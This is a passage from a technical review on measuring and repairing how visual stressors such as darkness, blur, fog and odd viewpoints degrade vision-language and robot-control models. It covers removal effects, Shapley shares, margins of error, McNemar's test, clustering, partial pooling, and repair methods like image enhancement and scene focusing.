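Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for the three models that choose actions partly at random, and the rates changed by less than 3 points. This doesn't rule out chance, because a constant rate of random failures would also give similar totals each time. Checking whether the same cases changed in both experiments would show whether chance explains the results. Chance is less of a concern for OpenVLA-OFT, which isn't one of the three models.

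Xiao and colleagues found that a robustness score averaged over 12 models fell from 16.5 with one category of stressor to 2.9 with three. They tested only three combinations, so the fall could partly reflect which stressors they chose.

### What removing one stressor would save

An engineer with a failing robot wants to know what to fix. The effect of removing a stressor is the resulting fall in the risk of failure while everything else stays the same:

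effect of removing a stressor = risk with all the stressors present − risk with all but that one

In a hypothetical example, a robot fails 10% of its errands in a bright room with a sharp image, 30% with blur alone, 30% with darkness alone, and 90% with both. When both are present, removing either one lowers the failure rate by 60 percentage points, from 90% to 30%. These two effects add up to 120 points, but the stressors together raised the failure rate by only 80.

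The sum is too large because most of the damage occurs only when both stressors are present. Removing either one prevents that damage, so the sum counts it twice. Shapley shares avoid this by averaging each stressor's effect over the two orders in which the stressors can be removed, as in the earlier example of fixing recognition and planning.

| Order | Blur adds | Darkness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blur first | 20 | 60 |
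| Darkness first | 60 | 20 |
| **Shapley share** | **40** | **40** |

The Shapley shares add up to the total damage of 80 points and are for dividing it among stressors in a report. But no repair in this example saves 40 points. Someone who can afford only a lamp needs the removal effect, which is 60 points.

Real pairs of stressors can behave in the opposite way. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) estimated these effects for OpenVLA with bad lighting and a changed camera viewpoint in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* They estimated that fixing the lighting alone would recover 4 points and restoring the viewpoint alone would recover 19, but doing both would recover 86. The measured gain from doing both was 85 points.

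Here, either stressor alone is usually enough to make the robot fail. An engineer who replaced the lamp, saw almost no improvement and put the old one back before adjusting the camera would conclude that neither mattered much. The Shapley shares, 35.5 points for lighting and 50.5 for viewpoint, at least show that both matter.

### Estimating the effect from one picture

Measuring a removal effect directly takes many runs with and without the stressor, which is slow and, on a real robot, can break things. Sobolewski and colleagues trained a model to estimate the effect from the current picture and instruction.

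An existing image-and-text model turns the input into a list of numbers. One part of the system extracts a description of the scene from that list, and another extracts a description of the stressors, which has a separate block of four numbers for each known type of stressor. A final part predicts the risk of failure from both descriptions. To estimate the effect of removing fog, the system sets the fog block to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, predicts the risk again and takes the difference between the two predictions.

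Setting a block to zero works only if zero means that the block's stressor, such as fog, is absent. Training therefore pushes each block towards zero in pictures without its stressor, and is designed to keep information about stressors out of the scene description. It also compares the risk predicted after a block is zeroed with the average prediction for pictures that never had that stressor.

In simulation, Sobolewski and colleagues ran OpenVLA and π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks under six stressors and 17 combinations, with 2,500 runs per model. They compared their estimates with those of three general-purpose VLMs. They showed each VLM one success and one failure per stressor and had it rate the stressor's responsibility from 0 to 10. The table shows the average error in percentage points when several stressors were present.

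| Method | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained risk model | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.8 | 31.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.2 | 30.7 |

Sobolewski and colleagues summarise this as about a threefold reduction in error. Across the table, the reduction ranges from 2.3 times to 4.8 times.

The comparison favours the trained model in two ways. It was trained on the outcomes of about 1,500 runs of the robot model in question, while the VLMs were given a handful of examples. The error calculation also treats a responsibility rating of 7 out of 10 as a claim that removing the stressor would save 70 points, which is not what the rating means.

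Asking which stressor to remove first is a fairer test of the VLMs, because the answer depends only on the order of their ratings. For π0.5, following the advice of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would recover 2.6 points less than the best choice, and following the trained model would recover 0.5 points less. For OpenVLA, the shortfall would be 9.8 points with Sol, the best of the VLMs, and 1.1 points with the trained model.

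A table of average failure rates might do nearly as well as the trained model. The model identifies which stressors are present with over 99% accuracy, so a program could look up how often the robot failed under that combination in the training runs and subtract the rate without the stressor. The published comparison doesn't include this method. Unlike a table, the trained model can account for differences such as thicker fog, and its estimates did vary when Sobolewski and colleagues changed the fog's density. But the reference values are also averages, each from only about 20 test runs of a combination, so the main results can't show whether the estimate is right for a particular scene.

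The hardware test ran a real robot arm 150 times on one task, putting a cube in a bowl. The researchers physically dimmed the room and added the extra object, but they added the blur and fog to the camera images digitally. The results measure how much removing each stressor helped when it was the only one present.

| Stressor | Measured | Trained model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 96 | 96 | 100 |
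| Fog | 56 | 56 | 70 |
| Blur | 24 | 27 | 45 |
| Extra object | 4 | 3 | 35 |

Sol ranked the stressors correctly but greatly overestimated the effect of the extra object, which is easy to see but nearly harmless. The trained model's match is less impressive than it looks because the measured values include the runs it learned from. Each condition also had only 25 runs, so a 4-point improvement means just one fewer failure.

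The method covers only stressors that someone labelled in the training data. A separate check on the picture can flag unfamiliar stressors, but it can't estimate how much removing them would help. When Sobolewski and colleagues held out one stressor at a time, the check gave a picture with the held-out stressor a higher novelty score than a familiar picture about 88% of the time.

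## How much data a result split by ability and stressor needs

Even a large benchmark can have too few examples per group when researchers split its results finely. RoboStressBench has 7,183 examples, but only 212 of them have an extreme camera angle, and those 212 cover five tasks.

### The margin of error in one cell

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

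margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much a score typically differs by chance from the model's true accuracy on questions of that kind. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

| Part of RoboStressBench | Examples | Margin at 50% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 7,183 | ±1.2 |
| Clutter, all tasks | 1,658 | ±2.4 |
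| Extreme viewpoint, all tasks | 212 | ±6.7 |
| Extreme viewpoint, one task, if spread evenly | about 42 | ±15 |
| Extreme viewpoint, state understanding, if the task mix matches the whole benchmark | about 19 | ±22 |

A score of 50% on 42 questions is compatible with a true accuracy from 35% to 65%. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions. A margin of ±5 points takes about 385 questions per combination of stressor and task, or roughly 31,000 for all 80 combinations (16 stressors and five tasks).

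Pictures in RoboStressBench can have several stressor labels, so the counts that Wu and colleagues give for each stressor add up to 10,552. That is an average of 132 per cell, which gives a margin of about ±8.5 points. But the cells share pictures, so one wrong answer can lower two scores.

Asking the same questions again helps less than adding new ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which answering every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats could cut it by at most two thirds in that example, because they don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

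These margins apply when the benchmark's questions represent a larger set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of February 2026 guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider range. A robot's owner needs to know accuracy on the wider range, since the robot will work in kitchens that aren't in the benchmark.

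### Eighty chances of a false alarm

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If no stressor affected any task, testing all 80 cells for a change in accuracy would still produce about four false positives (80 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 98% (1 − 0.95^80). Repeating the tests for all 16 models in RoboStressBench would produce about 64 false positives.

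The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 80 tests, this raises the multiplier in the margin formula from 1.96 to 3.42, so the margin for 42 questions grows from ±15 points to ±26. An engineer who names three important cells before seeing any results needs to correct for only three tests, which gives a margin of about ±18 points.

Merging stressors also reduces the number of tests. Grouping them by RoboStressBench's four dimensions would give 20 cells instead of 80, with about 458 examples each and margins near ±4.6 points. But merging averages over differences that the split was meant to show. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 73.2% on objects cut off by the frame and 56.6% on extreme camera angles, and both count as viewpoint stress.

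### What pairing gains

On extreme viewpoints, Qwen3.5-27B scores 64.6%, 8 points more than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, although their overall scores are almost equal. If the two models had answered separate sets of 212 questions, the margin on that gap would be ±9.3 points, so it could easily be chance. In fact they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Miller gives a formula that takes this into account:

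standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results on individual questions. If r were 0.5, the margin would shrink to ±6.6 points and the gap would look real. However, this gap is the largest of 16, one for each stressor, and correcting for 16 comparisons widens the margin to ±9.9. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and also concludes that claims about their ranking need both adjustments.

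Pairing can help even more when the same model answers clean and stressed versions of each question. In Bench-C, Sui and colleagues' benchmark of damaged pictures, 12.04% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.82% from wrong to right. With 42 questions and these rates of change, the margin of error on the drop in accuracy would be about ±12 points. If the clean and stressed questions were different, it would be ±21 points, and matching the paired margin would take about three times as many questions.

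Even so, 42 pairs are too few to detect the average loss in Bench-C, which was 7.2 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 250 pairs. Showing that a stressor hurts one ability more than another would require even more, because it involves comparing two losses. With 42 pairs in each cell, the margin of error on the difference between the losses would be about ±17 points.

### McNemar's test, step by step

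McNemar's test checks whether a difference between paired results could be due to chance. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) uses it to compare two planners for a simulated robot arm that has to put a red block in a target zone. One planner is Llama 3, a language model that receives the blocks' positions as text, and the other is a fixed script. Each planner ran 75 trials, paired so that both had the same starting positions, random seeds and faults.

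| Condition | Pairs | Script succeeded | Llama 3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated position readings | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets shifted out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted planner output | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Outdated readings and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **75** | **48 (64%)** | **33 (44%)** |

The first step is to sort the pairs by outcome. Both planners succeeded in 33 pairs and both failed in 27. The script alone succeeded in 15, and Llama 3 alone succeeded in none.

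The 60 pairs with matching outcomes don't favour either planner, so the test sets them aside. If the planners were equally good, each of the 15 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b disagreements in the script's favour and c in Llama 3's, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (15 − 1)² ÷ 15 = 13.07

The 1 corrects for the counts being whole numbers. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 13.07 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0003. With so few disagreements, the exact probability is also easy to calculate. The chance that 15 fair coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × 0.5^15, or about 0.00006.

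So chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the test can't show whether the comparison was fair. All 15 disagreements occurred under corrupted planner output, a fault that deletes parts of the plan's text or breaks its syntax. Llama 3 writes its plan as text, and the software rejects a damaged plan. The script never produces this text, so the fault can't affect it. A fairer comparison would convert the script's plan to text and corrupt that too. Joy acknowledges that this fault tests the text interface rather than the model's planning.

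The overall gap also depends on the mix of trials. If that fault had appeared in a tenth of the trials instead of a fifth, the gap would have been 10 points instead of 20.

### What zero disagreements can prove

Under the other conditions, the planners never disagreed in 60 pairs. Joy concludes that the language model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under physical faults and outdated readings. But zero disagreements in 60 pairs doesn't mean the true rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we look for the d at which 60 agreements in a row would happen 5% of the time:

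(1 − d)^60 = 0.05, so d ≈ 4.9%

The planners could therefore disagree in about one trial in 20, and a run like this would still not be surprising.

Even that limit is too low, because 27 of the 60 pairs couldn't reveal a weakness in Llama 3. The script failed those trials too, usually because the block slipped or the target was out of reach. Llama 3 could do worse than the script only in the 33 trials the script completed, and zero failures in 33 trials still allows a true failure rate as high as about 8.7%.

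The trials were also nearly identical. The task never changed, and Llama 3 always chose its most probable next word. When the targets were out of reach, all five repeats at each severity left the block at the same distance from the goal. If the 33 trials cover only a handful of different situations, the results are consistent with a much higher failure rate.

Success rates also hide a difference between the planners. When targets were moderately out of reach, both scored zero, but Llama 3 left the block 0.32 metres from the goal and the script left it 0.22 metres away. Joy's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Llama 3, when its output reached the robot intact, matched the script's success rate on one easy task.

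Each severity of each fault had only five pairs, and Joy warns against treating those results as separate findings. For five successes in five trials, the margin formula above gives ±0, which is clearly wrong. Joy instead uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts and here runs from 57% to 100%.

### Questions that share a picture

The same problem of near-copies occurs when several questions share a picture. If a model mistakes the glass for a vase, it may get every question about that photograph wrong. Statisticians call such groups clusters. When each picture has m questions, and the results of two questions about the same picture have correlation r, the margin of error grows by a factor of

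√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the 212 extreme-viewpoint questions came from 53 pictures with four questions each, and r were 0.5. The factor would be about 1.6, and the margin would rise from ±6.7 to ±10.6 points, about the same as for 85 independent questions.

The effect of clustering on the standard error is hard to guess without measuring it. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for reading tests that ask several questions about the same text, and they were three times the ordinary ones on one test but only 1.1 times on another.

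Robustness benchmarks create clusters by damaging the same picture in many ways. Bench-C has 80,655 damaged versions of 849 questions. Counting every version as independent gives a margin of ±0.3 points, while counting only the original questions gives ±3.4. The correct margin for questions of this kind is somewhere in between. Each LIBERO-MOR cell has 200 runs but only 40 tasks, so its margin could be from about ±7 to ±15 points, depending on how similar the runs of the same task are.

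A practical solution is to resample whole clusters, each made up of a picture and all its questions. A program draws pictures at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to rephrased versions of the same question. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

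### Borrowing data from other cells

If more questions are too expensive, partial pooling can make small cells less noisy. It draws each cell's score towards the average, and it draws noisy scores further than precise ones. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use this weighting:

pooled score = w × cell score + (1 − w) × predicted score

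w = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

In the simplest version, the predicted score is the average over all cells. Here d is the square of the cell's standard error, and σ is the typical distance between a cell's true score and the prediction. These models are called hierarchical because they estimate the individual cells and the pattern across them together.

Suppose cells average 80% and their true scores typically differ from that by 5 points. A cell with 18 right answers out of 25 scores 72%, with a standard error of about 9 points. That score gets a weight of 25 ÷ (25 + 81), or 0.24, so the cell's pooled score is about 78%. With 400 questions and the same 72%, the pooled score would be about 73%, because the larger sample gives the cell's own score most of the weight.

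Suppose the model can't handle transparent objects in one task and gets 10 of 25 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would do this badly less than once in 10,000 tries, so the failure is almost certainly real. But pooling raises the cell's score from 40% to about 72%, which makes it look only slightly weak. Pooling hides such an exception more strongly when the other cells are more alike.

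A better prediction for a cell would combine the average for its ability with the average for its stressor. But pooling towards that prediction shrinks the estimated interaction between ability and stressor, which researchers split the results to find.

Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they test one drug on several diseases that share a genetic change. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* describes a model that gives each disease some probability of not belonging with the others, in which case the model estimates the drug's effect on that disease from its own data alone. A similar model could be used for benchmark cells, where it would let one severe failure stand out.

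Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling can replace corrections like Bonferroni's. Corrections widen the intervals around the scores without moving the scores, while pooling moves the scores closer together, so fewer of them look exceptional by chance. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, take the same view and recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. Pooling works well when the cells are similar, but it can hide a cell that differs from the rest, which is often what a safety check is meant to find.

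Pooling alone may also improve estimates only a little. Kawano and colleagues estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 answers each. Estimating each task separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling towards a plain average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used earlier models' results on the same questions and grouped related tasks. The most useful extra information varied between datasets, so they recommend checking a pooling model against held-out data. A robot's raw score should appear next to the pooled one in any case.

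### A template for reporting each cell

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI evaluation. The calculations are routine, and *evalci* (2026) presents free software for paired, clustered and corrected comparisons. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters with every score, along with paired differences and their intervals.

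The template below adds the information needed for a result split by ability and stressor. Its entries are invented and cover state understanding in dim light, with two four-option questions per picture and a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same picture.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Questions and pictures | 200 questions, 100 pictures, each clean and dimmed |
| Clean score (95% interval) | 80% (74% to 86%) |
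| Stressed score (95% interval) | 65% (57% to 73%) |
| Changed answers | 40 right to wrong, 10 wrong to right |
| Paired loss (95% interval) | 15 points (7 to 23) |
| No-image score | 35% |
| Weight in the overall score | 10% |
| Chosen in advance? | Yes, one of three comparisons |
| Loss interval corrected for three comparisons | 6 to 24 points |

Compared with its score without images, the model gained 45 points from clean pictures and 30 from dimmed ones, so dimming left about two thirds of the gain. If the researchers had instead picked this cell after looking at all 80, they would need to correct for 80 comparisons, and the interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. They should also publish the dated list of planned comparisons, along with the result for each question so that others can recalculate the overall score with different weights.

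## Whether separate scores predict robot behaviour and guide repairs

Splitting a benchmark by ability and stressor can take thousands of extra questions. The effort is worthwhile if the separate scores predict which robots will succeed, or if they help engineers find repairs that work.

### Predicting robot success from eight models

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBench*, tested 18 VLMs on 6,092 questions in five dimensions:

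- instruction comprehension, including hints such as "I'm thirsty"
- perception reasoning, about the robot, the objects and the scene
- generalised planning, with different robots, objects, camera views and tasks
- affordance prediction, meaning where to grip an object, along what path to move it, or where the robot should stand
- failure analysis, or working out what went wrong in a failed attempt

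To find out whether such scores predict robot success, researchers turned eight open VLMs into vision-language-action models (VLAs). They added the same small network to each model to produce movements, then trained the whole model on robot data. They tested the resulting VLAs on two simulated benchmarks. In CALVIN, the robot attempts chains of five tasks in a scene it hasn't seen in training, and the score is based on how many it completes. LIBERO-10 has ten long tabletop tasks.

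The table shows the correlation between scores on each group of questions and robot performance. These correlations are calculated from the scores themselves, not from ranks as in the earlier comparisons.

| Questions about | CALVIN | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot type and camera view | 0.625 | −0.068 |
| Objects | 0.884 | 0.011 |
| Scenes | 0.833 | 0.064 |
| Grip points and movement paths | 0.053 | 0.677 |
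| Where the robot should stand | 0.075 | −0.680 |
| Errors in carrying out a movement | −0.057 | −0.259 |

Eight models are too few to establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that perception matters most in CALVIN and affordance prediction in LIBERO-10. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.98 for the 0.884 correlation and from about −0.05 to 0.94 for the 0.677 correlation.

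The eight models also aren't independent, because six are Qwen models and two are PaliGemma. The PaliGemma models scored 17% to 18% on object questions and completed about 3.5 of the five CALVIN tasks. The Qwen models scored 41% to 52% and completed about 4.0. Two clusters like these produce a high correlation even if scores within each cluster are unrelated. Among the six Qwen models alone, the correlation with CALVIN is −0.23 for object questions and −0.03 for scene questions. The Qwen model with the lowest object score, Qwen3-VL-2B, did best in CALVIN.

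The Qwen models completed between 3.86 and 4.14 tasks on average, so there was little difference to predict. The object score may still help rule out a much weaker model family, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between similar models.

The LIBERO-10 result is weaker still. All eight models scored between 17% and 28% on grip points and movement paths, and GPT-5.4 averaged about 26% on the same questions without seeing the pictures, so these scores show hardly any ability that could help a robot. Seven of the eight models also had success rates between 43.0% and 46.8%, a range smaller than the margin of error on each rate (about ±4.4 points for 500 runs). Knowing where to grip has a correlation of 0.677 with success, but knowing where to stand has one of −0.680, which is equally good evidence that it does harm. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level.

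Luo and colleagues left planning and instruction comprehension out of this comparison. RoboBench's planning score would be a poor measure of how degraded images affect a model. On long plans, GPT-5.4 scored 73.7 without images and 70.9 with them, so darkening the images could hardly lower its score. The perception questions depend more on the images, as GPT-5.4 scored 56.2% with them and 27.1% without.

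### Why a good VLM can make a poor VLA

Luo and colleagues took their training method from *VLM4VLA* (2026), which reports over 100 experiments with nine models in three environments. It found a notable gap between how well a VLM answers standard questions about images and how useful it is inside a VLA. The paper attributes this gap mainly to the difference between answering questions and controlling movement, rather than to differences between simulated and real images. The experiments used no physical robots, so this explanation still needs to be tested on hardware.

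The two papers are compatible because *VLM4VLA* looked at general question benchmarks and RoboBench looked at questions about robot tasks. But 10 of RoboBench's 12 correlations aren't significant either.

Some failures also have little to do with what a VLM benchmark measures. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested four models on a low-cost physical robot arm and identified unstable execution as a dominant source of failure. A model that scores highly on recognising glasses can still fail a task if the gripper shakes and drops the glass.

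Separate scores may better predict the success of a VLM that plans in text, since its benchmark answers resemble the plans it writes. In ViPlan's hard block tasks, for example, accuracy on which blocks were topmost identified the weakest of four models with equal overall accuracy, because every move depended on knowing which blocks were topmost. RoboBench's broad question groups have no such direct link to a particular movement.

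### Predicting success and finding its cause

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* introduces NativeEmbodied, a benchmark that links basic skills more closely to full tasks. The VLM controls a simulated agent through simple movements and chooses every distance and angle itself, such as how many metres to move ahead. Four tests cover the basic skills of perception, alignment with a target, navigation and planning. Three full tasks (exploration, interaction and search) combine these skills. Because the basic and full tasks use the same kinds of movement, a difference in scores between them is less likely to come from a change in answer format.

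The paper concludes that weak basic skills severely constrain performance on the full tasks. In the substitution experiment described earlier, though, help with navigation and planning improved performance significantly, while perfect perception did not.

This seems to conflict with RoboBench, where object and scene perception had the highest correlations with success in CALVIN. The tasks and models differ, but both results could be true even for the same robot. Stronger models tend to be better at recognising objects and at other skills, so an object score can predict success even when recognition isn't limiting the robot's performance. A correlation can help an engineer choose a model, but choosing a repair requires knowing what happens when one ability improves and the others stay the same.

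### Editing a difficult picture

Wu and colleagues built a repair called StressDART to go with RoboStressBench. It processes one picture and question at a time, with no further training of the VLM:

1. Qwen3-VL-4B names the main stressor, giving both its dimension, such as lighting, and a specific category, such as a picture that is too dark overall.
2. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, makes a change suited to that category. It may brighten a dark picture or zoom in on a small object. When no correction is safe, it leaves the picture alone or changes it only slightly.
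3. Qwen3-VL-4B answers the question using the original picture, the edited picture and the name of the stressor.

This raised the model's accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. When the last step used only the edited picture, accuracy was 48.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original picture is a useful reference when editing changes small details, but the 0.1-point difference is about seven questions on the full benchmark and could easily be chance.

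We have only overall accuracy for StressDART, so we can't tell which ability improved. The 5.8-point gain could be the same on every task, or it could combine a 15-point rise in target grounding with a 12-point fall in planning, because the benchmark has about four times as many target grounding questions as planning questions. The second outcome would be bad for a robot that needs the VLM mainly to plan.

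According to Wu and colleagues, some correct answers became wrong when the editor changed something the question depended on, or when the stressor the model named wasn't the real cause of the difficulty. They don't report how many.

The 5.8-point gain may be partly an artefact. Qwen-Image-Edit also helped create some of the benchmark's stressed pictures, and it may be unusually good at undoing its own kind of edit. Reporting the gain separately for real photographs would show whether this inflated the result. Wu and colleagues also write that editing took about 150 GPU-hours for "the evaluated subset", but they don't give its size. The 43.2% baseline is the model's score on the full benchmark, so if the subset was easier, part of the gain came from the choice of questions.

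Editing took at least about 75 seconds of GPU time per picture, and more if the subset was smaller than the whole benchmark. Evaluating all 14 open models on the benchmark took only about 48 GPU-hours. A robot could wait 75 seconds before a single important decision, but not before every movement.

### Darkness, sensor noise and enhancement

Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkEQA* (the benchmark discussed earlier as DarkQA), tested a repair for one stressor at several strengths. They took 3,911 pictures from 52 scanned homes and generated about 9,400 multiple-choice questions of five types:

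- what kind of room this is
- whether the room suits a purpose, such as sleeping
- whether a certain object is in the picture
- what an object is like, for example its colour
- which object is closest

They then darkened the pictures to five levels, from L1, which keeps a quarter of the light, to L5, which keeps 1/512. Each level has one version that is only darker and another that also has simulated sensor noise, including random variation in the light reaching the sensor and horizontal bands from its electronics. Finally, they ran the pictures through DarkIR, an existing program for enhancing dark images.

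The table averages their results for six open VLMs, which scored 73.0% on the original pictures.

| Level | Light left | Dark | Dark, enhanced | Dark and noisy | Dark and noisy, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/4 | 72.7% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| L2 | 1/16 | 72.0% | 71.7% | 65.4% | 57.4% |
| L3 | 1/64 | 69.0% | 70.9% | 59.9% | 53.9% |
| L4 | 1/181 | 62.7% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 58.7% |
| L5 | 1/512 | 47.8% | 68.9% | 37.4% | 61.5% |

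Darkness alone does little damage until L3. Adding noise costs about 6 points even at L1, a loss that tests with noise-free dimming miss.

Without noise, enhancement restores most of the accuracy lost to darkness. At L5, it brings accuracy to within about 4 points of the original. With noise, it lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points at L1 to L3, but raises it by 7 points at L4 and 24 at L5. An engineer who tested enhancement only on the darkest images might leave it on all the time and make the robot perform worse in an ordinary dim room.

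Park and colleagues suggest that enhancement programs may suit certain levels of darkness better than others. The table supports this, because noisy pictures gave better results after enhancement at L5 than at L3, although the L5 pictures started with an eighth as much light. Noise must also matter, since enhancement did little harm to noise-free pictures at L1 to L3. One possible explanation is that brightening a mildly dark picture makes its grain more prominent when the model could already see the objects, while a nearly black picture shows so little that brightening it helps much more than the grain hurts.

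The large recovery at L5 may overstate how well enhancement would work with a real camera. Park and colleagues add the noise before they darken the picture, so darkening dims the objects and the noise together, and enhancement can brighten both again. In a real dark room, the light from the objects is weaker, but some of the sensor's noise stays the same.

The losses also depend on the type of question. Accuracy falls below the no-image level, as mentioned earlier, from L4 for colours and from L5 for room types. A model given no image can still guess a common colour, whereas a VLM shown a nearly black picture may answer that the object is black. Park and colleagues show these losses only in a plot and don't split the enhancement results by question type, so enhancement might restore the outlines of objects but not their colours, and the averages wouldn't show it.

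Scores on well-lit pictures predicted scores on dark ones poorly. Qwen3-VL-8B and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B both scored about 74% on the original pictures, but on the darkest noisy ones the 8B model scored 42.8% and the 32B model 31.5%. GPT-4o started at a similar 74.8% and fell only to 59.3%.

### A perception repair tested on whole tasks

StressDART, DarkEQA and the test of BEAR's tool-using agent measured answers to questions, whereas *Dive into the Scene* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured task success. Its system, SceneDiver, tries to stop a VLM from confusing the objects it needs with others nearby. SceneDiver first lists the objects and their relations, and the VLM picks out regions that may matter. The VLM then looks at each region up close and keeps it, discards it or searches next to it. Finally, SceneDiver darkens and blurs everything outside the kept regions, and the VLM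 chooses an action.

In a simulated assembly task with decoy pieces, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate from 14.7% to 28.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7% to 46.7%. Each figure is an average over five runs of 30 scenes.

SceneDiver raised success for all six VLMs on all four kinds of instruction in a harder version of EmbodiedBench's navigation tasks. More reasoning time didn't produce the same gains. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on basic instructions rose from 68.0% to 70.0% with extra reasoning, but to 74.7% with SceneDiver. So the improvement probably comes from more than extra computation.

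It is less clear whether the improvement comes from better perception. If SceneDiver mainly helped models recognise the target, we might expect the largest gain on instructions that identify the target by colour or shape. Averaged over the six models, the gain on those instructions was 8.1 points, the same as on basic instructions. All the navigation tasks had small or partly hidden targets, which might explain the similar gains. A before-and-after test of target recognition in the same scenes would be better evidence.

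Xiao and colleagues also trained a faster version as an add-on for OpenVLA-OFT and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. The add-on raised success rates under all five types of disturbance in all four task groups, with only 2.64% more computation. The largest gain, 9.6 points, came on tests that changed the arm's starting pose, which isn't a visual disturbance. The add-on is useful, but this result doesn't show that it corrected the fault it was designed for.

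### What a convincing repair test needs

A repair aimed at a diagnosed fault should improve the cell where the fault appeared, leave the other cells no worse, and raise task success. Suppose a robot's VLM has trouble locating objects in dim light, and an engineer adds image enhancement. A successful repair might produce these invented results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Locating objects, dim | 50% | 65% |
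| Locating objects, bright | 80% | 80% |
| Judging object states, dim | 60% | 59% |
| Errands completed, dim | 40% | 52% |
| Errands completed, bright | 70% | 70% |

The bright conditions matter because the repair may activate when it isn't needed. In DarkEQA's mildly dark images, a similar repair did more harm than the darkness. The engineer should also count the answers that the repair changed from right to wrong.

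Showing that a repair does no harm takes a lot of data. If it changes 10% of the answers in a cell, as many for the better as for the worse, the engineer needs about 430 paired questions to rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 52% of errands, the engineer would need about 160 paired attempts, assuming that 30% of the outcomes change. The engineer should run these tests on new scenes, because a repair chosen for doing well on one set of pictures will usually look better on that set than on others.

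The test also needs a comparison that uses the same amount of computation without the diagnosis, such as randomly chosen edits for StressDART. If random edits raised accuracy just as much, naming the stressor would have added no further improvement.

A partial match to this pattern can still guide the next step. If the robot locates objects better but completes no more errands, the diagnosed weakness may be real but less important than it seemed, or a second fault may block the same errands. Repairing that fault as well, as in the earlier example with a perfect object list and a perfect planner, would show which explanation is right. If errands improve but the diagnosed cell doesn't, the engineer still has to find out why the repair works, because it may otherwise fail when the lighting, the camera or the VLM changes.
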